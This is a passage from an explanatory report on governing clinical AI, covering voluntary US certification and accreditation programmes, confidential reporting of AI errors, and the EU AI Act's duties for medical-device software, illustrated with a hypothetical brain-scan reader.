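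| Reported duration | Three weeks at Hackensack Meridian | Six to nine months |
| First awards | Hackensack Meridian Health | Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx |

The durations aren't directly comparable. URAC's, which comes from the consultancy BHM, includes the applicant's self-assessment.

In *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation*, URAC chief executive Shawn Griffin (2026) lists the standards. Every applicant needs clinical, technical and ethical leadership for AI, written contracts, an analysis of AI's likely impact, and a plan for keeping the business running if something fails. Users must also test and monitor AI in their own setting and verify that it suits their population. Such a test could have exposed the poor results that the University of Michigan found for the original Epic sepsis model.

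Developers seeking accreditation must document how they built and trained a system, tested it before release, and dealt with drift and false findings. They must also disclose the system's intended use, the features of its data, its test results and its limitations. These disclosures resemble the source attributes that federal rules will soon stop requiring, so accreditation could partly replace that requirement, but only for developers that choose to apply.

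URAC's review board sees applications without the applicants' names, which should keep a famous hospital from getting an easier review. "Nobody can buy our accreditation," URAC's Griffin told Fierce Healthcare in *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. However, documents alone can't show whether nurses use a tool as the policy requires, which the Joint Commission's interviews might reveal.

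URAC announced its first three AI accreditation awards on 3 August 2026, and none went to a hospital. According to Raths in *First Organizations Earn URAC’s AI Accreditation*, Guidehealth helps insurers and health systems connect patients with care programmes, and RediMinds is an AI consulting firm that also runs a dispute-resolution centre. Both qualified as developers and users. SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy, qualified for its use of AI in daily operations.

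*URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the review led RediMinds to write formal rules on "shadow AI" (tools that staff use without approval), restrict what staff could enter into public chatbots, and tell people more about its use of AI. These changes are plausible and useful, but RediMinds sells AI services to healthcare organisations and has appeared in a promotional session with URAC, so both have a commercial reason to present accreditation as worthwhile. Guidehealth's favourable comments came from its chief growth and technology officer, and accredited companies hope the seal will help them grow.

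URAC describes the programme inconsistently. In a notice on its website, it states that accreditation does not certify an AI system's safety, effectiveness or compliance with the law. On the same page, it says accreditation "helps health systems, hospitals, and provider organizations ensure AI tools are safe, ethical, effective". The notice more accurately describes what the reviewers examine. A buyer who reads only the promotional claim could easily skip its own tests of the AI tools.

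### Reporting AI errors

Reviewers assess a hospital during certification, but many faults appear only later. The 2025 guidance therefore recommends that hospitals voluntarily send confidential, "blinded" reports of AI-related safety events to an independent organisation, which can warn others without revealing where the events happened.

Suppose an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note, and a pharmacist notices before the patient gets the drug. Under the guidance, the hospital should record this near miss in its internal system like any other safety event. It can then send a version without the patient's details to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects such reports. If the tool is a regulated medical device, the FDA's reporting channels also apply.

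The hospital could also report the error to ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation that has run a network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 it expanded the network to cover AI explicitly. ECRI asks for reports of any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or created a risk, whether or not it reached a patient. Reporting is free. Clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, ECRI informs manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

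The sender's protection depends on where the report goes. ECRI promises confidentiality to those who use its problem-reporting network. The vendor's guide *Preparing for Joint Commission AI Certification* explains that reports to a Patient Safety Organization also have legal protection. A 2005 law makes them confidential and privileged, so an injured patient's lawyer generally can't use them in court, though the patient's medical record remains available. ECRI also runs a Patient Safety Organization, separate from its network, so a hospital worried about lawsuits should check which of the two will receive its report.

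Staff can report an AI error only if they recognise it. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. About 11 people (9%) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, but the share who were unsure is striking for a group made up mostly of such leaders. The reporting system at Veterans Affairs had no category for AI, a problem that ECRI's new channel solves for the people who use it.

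Voluntary reports can't show how often a tool fails. If ECRI received 100 reports about one AI scribe and ten about another, the first might be worse, or it might have ten times as many users or users who are more conscientious about reporting. ECRI complains that no central body tracks how often healthcare AI produces incorrect output. Its network will reveal kinds of failure, but calculating a failure rate would also require counting how often staff use each tool and checking the cases nobody reported.

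Blinded reporting also sacrifices some accountability to encourage candour. A hospital that fears punishment will report less, so other hospitals will learn less from its mistakes. But if outsiders can't find out which hospital kept a faulty AI scribe running for six months, they can't hold it to account. The Joint Commission and CHAI defend voluntary reporting partly because it could avoid a "stifling regulatory burden". Giving up some accountability seems reasonable for near misses, but when an error seriously harms a patient, confidential learning should not be the only response.

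### How many organisations have a certificate

At least nine organisations held one of the two seals by December 2026. Hackensack Meridian still seems to be the only holder of the Joint Commission's AI certificate. URAC had announced eight accredited organisations by early September and may have accredited more since. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said in August that many of its member health systems were preparing to apply for the Joint Commission's certificate.

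Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the American College of Radiology, a professional body, has launched an accreditation for radiology facilities, with ten pilot sites planned for 2027. This third programme will evaluate how each facility governs, deploys and monitors AI. A programme limited to radiology could set more specific tests than one that has to cover every kind of AI. For example, it could check how many fractures a detector misses on images from the facility's own machines.

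### Objections to certification

Because certification is voluntary, the first hospitals to apply will probably be those that already manage AI well. Hackensack Meridian, which spent four years preparing, fits this pattern. A hospital with no inventory of its AI tools and no local tests can choose not to apply, and its patients will have no reason to notice.

Griffin's main reply is that accreditors can act when governments don't. URAC saw no need for an AI programme while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, but began work on one after President Trump rescinded the order. Accreditors can also revise their standards faster than regulators can. Griffin writes on one of his slides that regulation sets the standard for safety and accreditation sets the standard for quality. This works less well when there is little regulation, because a hospital that ignores the higher accreditation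 standard may have no regulatory standard to meet.

England's clinical safety standards apply throughout the NHS, but no central body monitors compliance. The American programmes check only organisations that ask to be checked. Insurers and large health systems could narrow this gap in coverage by buying only from accredited vendors, and BHM says people in the industry expect them to do so.

The Joint Commission's certification fee depends on the type and size of the organisation, and staff time may well cost more than the fee. Both bodies insist that small organisations can take part. Griffin says URAC doesn't expect a community clinic to have a team of 27 people or the same arrangements as a large teaching hospital. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Joint Commission leaders describe their certificate as suitable for small rural clinics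 too. The guidance advises hospitals to use their existing quality and safety teams where they can. That should keep the paperwork down, but a small hospital still needs someone who can test a model, or a partner willing to do it.

Another difficulty is that the organisation under review pays the reviewer. URAC's anonymous applications prevent favouritism towards a particular applicant, but they don't remove an accreditor's general interest in having many satisfied customers. Medicare's supervision limits this problem in ordinary hospital accreditation, but neither AI programme seems to have a comparable supervisor.

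Critics may also suspect that large companies will write standards they can easily meet. CHAI's members, about 3,000 in all, include technology firms. URAC's advisory committee had experts from the drug company Pfizer, the imaging-AI company Aidoc, the health technology company Verily and the insurers' association AHIP. The bodies can reply that standards written without developers might be unworkable. They can also point out that community health centres helped with CHAI's playbooks, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

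The published standards contain no proof that incumbents shaped them to their own advantage. They set no accuracy threshold, which suits vendors, but this also suits hospitals, and there are legitimate reasons for it. The guidance does recommend its writers' own products, CHAI's model card and the Joint Commission's earlier data certificate. Readers could more easily judge who influenced the standards if both bodies published the comments they received on their drafts and explained which ones they rejected.

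The hardest objection to answer is that neither body appears to have evidence that certification improves care. The programmes are too new for a proper study, and the testimonials come from organisations that hold the seal. Healthcare Dive cites a survey in which only 27% of clinicians knew how their organisation was handling AI governance. Researchers could ask staff the same question before and after certification, and compare the answers with those from similar hospitals that didn't apply. They could also measure how many tools each hospital had tested on its own patients, and how long faulty ones stayed in use. The accreditors could publish how many applicants fail or have to make changes before they pass, since patients would learn very little from a certificate that every applicant gets.

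## Legal duties under the EU AI Act

European hospitals and their suppliers will have to obey the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, whereas the Joint Commission's certificate is voluntary. The Act turns most of the seven requirements that the EU's expert group published in 2019 into legal duties. A company that breaches the main ones risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. For AI in medical devices, these duties start only on 2 August 2028, and a reform now under negotiation could remove them before then.

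### From a requirement to a document

In 2019 the expert group wanted AI systems to be open to audit, but developers could refuse. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to produce the records that such an audit needs. For example, AI Act Explorer's *Article 12* says that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace dangerous situations, notice substantial changes and monitor how the system works. If a patient's sepsis treatment came late, an inspector could ask for the log of the system's scores from that night.

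The table follows all seven requirements into the Act.

| 2019 requirement | Duty in the Act | What an inspector can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The list of risks, the reasons for accepting those that remain, and the test results |
| Privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Data governance (Article 10) | Records of where the data came from, whom they represent and how the developer looked for bias |
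| Transparency | Instructions for use (Article 13) | The instructions, including the stated accuracy and known limits |
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) | The features that let a user disregard, override or stop the system |
| Accountability | Technical documentation (Article 11), event logs (Article 12) and a quality management system (Article 17) | The technical file, the logs and the company's written procedures |
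| Societal and environmental well-being | No comparable duty | Nothing specific |

The inspector would come from a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. For medical software, this is normally the authority that already polices medical devices. It can demand documents and training data, order a company to correct or withdraw a product, and start proceedings for a fine. It is therefore a forum in Bovens's full sense, which the expert group could not create.

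Bagave and colleagues object that such laws specify what organisations should do and leave them to work out how. This is true of much of the Act, but some articles are fairly precise. Article 9, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, requires the developer to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The developer must then consider foreseeable misuse, add what it learns from systems already in use, and reduce the risks it has found. Someone must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must also test the system before sale, using measures and thresholds set beforehand. The team with the invented skin cancer tool followed the same rule when it chose 90% before seeing any results. But the Act sets no such number, so a developer that chose 70% would have to defend its choice to an assessor or an inspector, and the outcome would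 depend on how rigorously they questioned it.

The Act's data article requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. Checking for bias can conflict with privacy when it requires data on ethnicity. The Act therefore lets developers use such sensitive data to find and correct bias only if no other data would work and they protect the data, share them with nobody and delete them afterwards. An amendment from July 2026 permits hospitals to do the same but does not oblige them to. The ban on sharing could make it difficult for a hospital that finds a bias to show the vendor the cases behind it.

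The quality management system is the developer's written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. It has to include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, so the developer could no longer tell an inspector that responsibility was shared.

The Act does less for redress, the fourth part of the expert group's accountability requirement. Anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority, but a patient who wants compensation has to rely on other laws, such as those on negligence and defective products.

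### Which medical AI is high-risk

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Medical AI can become high-risk in two ways.

Healthcare AI usually becomes high-risk under the AI Act through the medical device rules. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes by risk, and only those in the lowest class generally avoid such an assessment. Software that informs a diagnosis or a choice of treatment is almost always above the lowest class. As OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains, the AI Act does not change a device's class. A manufacturer therefore has to determine the class before working out whether the system is high-risk.

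An AI system can also be high-risk if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. In healthcare, these include sorting emergency calls, triaging emergency patients, setting health insurance prices, and deciding for a public authority who is eligible for healthcare services. A score like the American one that picked patients for extra care might fall under the eligibility category if a public body in Europe used it to decide who got that care.

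Many other uses in healthcare fall outside the high-risk class:

- software for appointments, billing or staff rotas;
- a scribe that only records and transcribes a consultation (one that suggests a diagnosis would probably be a medical device);
- wellness apps with no medical purpose;
- AI that a drug company develops and uses solely for scientific research;
- probably most software that a hospital builds for its own patients, because the device rules don't require an outside assessment for it.

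The last exclusion is odd, since software that a hospital builds for itself can be as dangerous as a commercial product and may have been tested less. Hospitals that build such tools must still meet the general safety requirements in the medical device rules.

Some duties apply whatever an AI system's level of risk. Hospitals must take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, although since July 2026 they have not had to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. Developers of chatbots must make sure that patients know they are dealing with a machine.

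A hospital can also make an ordinary tool high-risk by changing its purpose. If it adopts a general chat tool for diagnosing patients, it could take on the developer's duties. The original developer must then normally hand over documents, explain known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its product into a high-risk system. Makers of general chat tools have good reason to include this restriction in their terms. A hospital in the position of Veterans Affairs could then owe a regulator a technical file that it cannot write.

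### A brain-scan reader under two laws

A hypothetical company sells software that checks head CT scans for bleeding and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. If the software misses a bleed, the scan may wait for hours. The software is high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

The device rules already require the company to evaluate the software clinically, manage its risks, keep a technical file and monitor its performance after sale. The AI Act adds detailed requirements for training data, logs and human oversight, and extends risk management to cover risks to fundamental rights. The company can use one quality system and one technical file for both laws, as long as it covers each law in full. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) gives official answers to questions about combining the two.

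The table separates the company's duties from the hospital's, which come mainly from the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Subject | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Foresees harms, such as a small bleed missed on a blurred scan, and reduces them | Suspends the software and reports it if following the instructions may endanger patients |
| Data | Shows that its training and test scans represent the intended patients and scanners | Feeds in suitable scans, so far as it controls them |
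| Instructions | States the accuracy, the known limits and the suitable scanners | Uses the software accordingly |
| Oversight | Lets radiologists see and change the order of the list | Assigns people with the training, authority and support to do so |
| Logs | Builds in automatic recording | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| After sale | Collects performance data and corrects faults | Monitors the software and immediately reports serious incidents, first to the manufacturer |

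This settles some of the disputes that the problem of many hands creates. The hospital would be in breach if it ran the software on newborns when the instructions restricted its use to adults. If the software failed on a scanner that the instructions listed as suitable, an inspector would investigate the company first. It is less clear who is accountable if the radiologists stopped looking at the bottom of the list. The hospital must properly support them in overseeing the software, but the Act can't guarantee that they have time to do it.

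The Act does rather little for the patient. Hospitals must tell people that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them only if the system is on the Annex III list, and the brain-scan reader is not. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights before using a system also covers only listed uses. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital that ignored its duties might pay no fine.

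### What a notified body checks

A *notified body* carries out the outside assessment. Notified bodies are organisations that a national authority has approved to examine products, and many are private companies. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, as a hospital pays the Joint Commission, but can't legally sell the device without the certificate.

For the brain-scan reader, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. Under Annex VII of the Act, it can also:

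- get full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them;
- ask for more evidence or further tests, and run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's;
- examine the trained model itself, as a last resort and with stated reasons;
- require the manufacturer to retrain the model before applying again, if the training data were inadequate.

These powers go much further than those of AstraZeneca's auditors, who saw no data or outputs. The powers were nearly removed for medical devices. During negotiations over the 2026 amendments, BSI (2026), a British company that works as a notified body, pointed out that a draft removed the references to these checks on datasets. BSI earns money from such assessments, but it was right about the effect. The final text kept the checks and added regular surveillance of the quality system.

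Notified bodies may test products but do not have to test every one. Under the medical device procedure, which the AI Act requires them to follow, they may examine the technical files of only a sample of a manufacturer's medium-risk devices. If a company has 20 similar scan readers, they might therefore closely examine the data behind only a few.

Under the Council of the EU's text of the Act, a certificate for AI in a regulated product lasts at most five years. The notified body can suspend or withdraw it earlier if the system no longer meets the requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if the software keeps learning after sale, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The exception is sensible for small adjustments, but it makes the plan for those changes one of the most important documents in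 the file.

Once official technical standards exist, a manufacturer that follows them can presume that it complies with the parts of the Act they cover. Standards committees will therefore decide much of what "sufficiently representative" means in practice. The standards have been late, which is one reason lawmakers gave for postponing the duties.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed two sets of duties. The duties for uses on the Annex III list had been due on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later.

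| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidelines on combining the Act with product rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties it will limit |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses on the Annex III list |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
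| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

The law firm CMS also gives August 2028 as the date for medical devices. Emergency triage software can be both a medical device and a listed high-risk use. The Digital Omnibus states that the manufacturer should then follow the device assessment procedure, but it does not specify whether the August 2028 date or the December 2027 date for listed uses applies. A cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier date.

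If a company lawfully sells one copy of the brain-scan reader before the duties start, it can keep selling the same version without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The hospital's duties under the Act don't apply to that version either, though the device rules do. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but it isn't clear whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

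This exemption spares companies from reassessing products that hospitals already rely on. It also gives them a reason to launch in the summer of 2028 and then avoid significant improvements, which seems like the wrong incentive for software whose performance drifts.

### Could medical devices leave the high-risk regime?

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the medical device rules. The proposal would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, which now includes medical devices.

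For products in Section B, the Digital Omnibus leaves only a few articles in force, on classification, real-world testing and amendments to other laws. The articles on risk management, data, logs, instructions and oversight would no longer bind the maker of the brain-scan reader. Lawmakers expect equivalent requirements to be added to the rules for each kind of product "in due course", but manufacturers would not have to meet them until then. The hospital's duties under Article 26 might not return at all, because the device rules mostly cover manufacturers.

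The Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. It also required the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Moving medical devices to Section B would be much less risky with a similar deadline.

The reform could also remove some software from the high-risk category without changing the list. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, notes that the proposal relaxes the classification rules for certain devices. If a program moved to the lowest device class and no longer needed a notified body, it would normally stop being high-risk.

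The proposal was still under negotiation in the autumn of 2026. Until lawmakers agree on it, all the duties are due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. A company that stopped preparing because it expected to leave the regime would be taking a considerable risk.

### Duplication or weaker protection

Manufacturers argue that they will have to do the same work twice. In *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), the German medical technology association BVMed warns of conflicting obligations and says it wants the device rules to take precedence. BVMed also complained in March 2026 that the system for applying the Act did not yet work, because no notified bodies were authorised under the Act and no official standards existed.

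EANM's *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), written by nuclear medicine clinicians, supports strict rules for devices but describes software certification as too complex, slow and expensive. It also calls for more capacity at notified bodies. A statement by DIHK (2026), which represents the German chambers of commerce, notes that many older device certificates expire in late 2027 and 2028. Notified bodies will therefore be recertifying older devices just as companies bring them AI systems to assess under the AI Act.

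The Omnibus only partly addresses this. Notified bodies for devices can assess AI without a separate designation if an authority has already checked their competence, but the Omnibus's preamble describes this as an 18-month arrangement. That period ends in January 2028, six months before the device duties start. If the new designations are slow, there could be too few assessors when those duties begin.

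The argument about duplication is weaker than the one about capacity. The Act already lets companies merge the overlapping requirements for risk management, quality systems and technical files, and the Commission can limit particular duties where the device rules give equal protection. The preamble to the Omnibus presents the Act's requirements as additions to the device rules, aimed at problems such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. This seems right for training data and logs, which the device rules treat in much less detail. Industry still wants change. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* describes a November 2026 conference where speakers asked for a simpler system for healthcare products.

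Patient and consumer groups are concerned about delay and weaker protection. A year's delay also means another year of products that may never have to meet the duties, because versions already on sale are exempt. Patients can't easily protect themselves, since they rarely choose the software or know that a hospital uses it. The concern about weaker protection is mainly about the proposed move to Section B. The German association of testing bodies, whose members would lose business, shares this concern. According to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned in September 2026 that medical devices might be quietly removed from the AI Act through the device reform.

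Both sides have a point, though they are partly addressing different issues. Starting the duties in 2027 without standards or assessors could have kept useful software from patients without making the remaining software any safer. That justifies delaying the duties, but not removing them or exempting products indefinitely because a company sold the first copy before the deadline.

### One certificate, many hospitals

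A certificate for the brain-scan reader would be good evidence that the company looked for risks, tested the software against a threshold and satisfied an outside reviewer who had access to the data. It would be much weaker evidence of how many bleeds the software finds at a particular hospital.

Suppose the company tested the software on 100 bleeds at each of six hospitals. It found 96% of them at each of five hospitals and 84% at the sixth, which has older scanners. The company states the average, 94%, in its instructions. That figure is correct, and the notified body may have checked it, but a seventh hospital with scanners like those at the sixth would miss about 16 bleeds in every 100, four times as many as most of the others. The instructions are supposed to describe circumstances that affect accuracy, so they ought to mention old scanners, but the company can include this only if it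 analysed its results by scanner.

The software's threshold may not suit every hospital, as happened with the Australian hip-fracture detector and the revised Epic sepsis model. Under the Act, a company can presume that it meets the relevant data requirement if it trained and tested the system on data that reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of its intended use. But that setting can legitimately be as broad as "adult emergency patients in the EU", which covers thousands of very different hospitals.

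The hospital can't fill the gap by reading the technical file, because it receives only the instructions. The file goes to the notified body and the authorities, who must keep it confidential. Article 26 doesn't explicitly require the hospital to test the software on its own patients before relying on it. The hospital must monitor the software on the basis of the instructions, so it will probably do little monitoring if the manufacturer asks for little. A hospital would do better to ask for the results from each test site before it signs the contract, and to run the software on its own scans for a few months without using the output in patient care.

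Logs would help the hospital afterwards, but the six-month minimum is short. A missed brain bleed usually becomes obvious within days, while a missed lung tumour may not be discovered for a year or more. The Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so a hospital that screens for cancer should keep its logs for years.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures arise from how people and software divide the work. The log of the brain-scan reader might record that it put a scan in 40th place at 2:10 and that a radiologist opened it at 6:30. It would not record that the night radiologist had assumed the software would catch anything urgent, or that the day radiologist thought a colleague had already checked the list,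 so an investigator would have to ask them.
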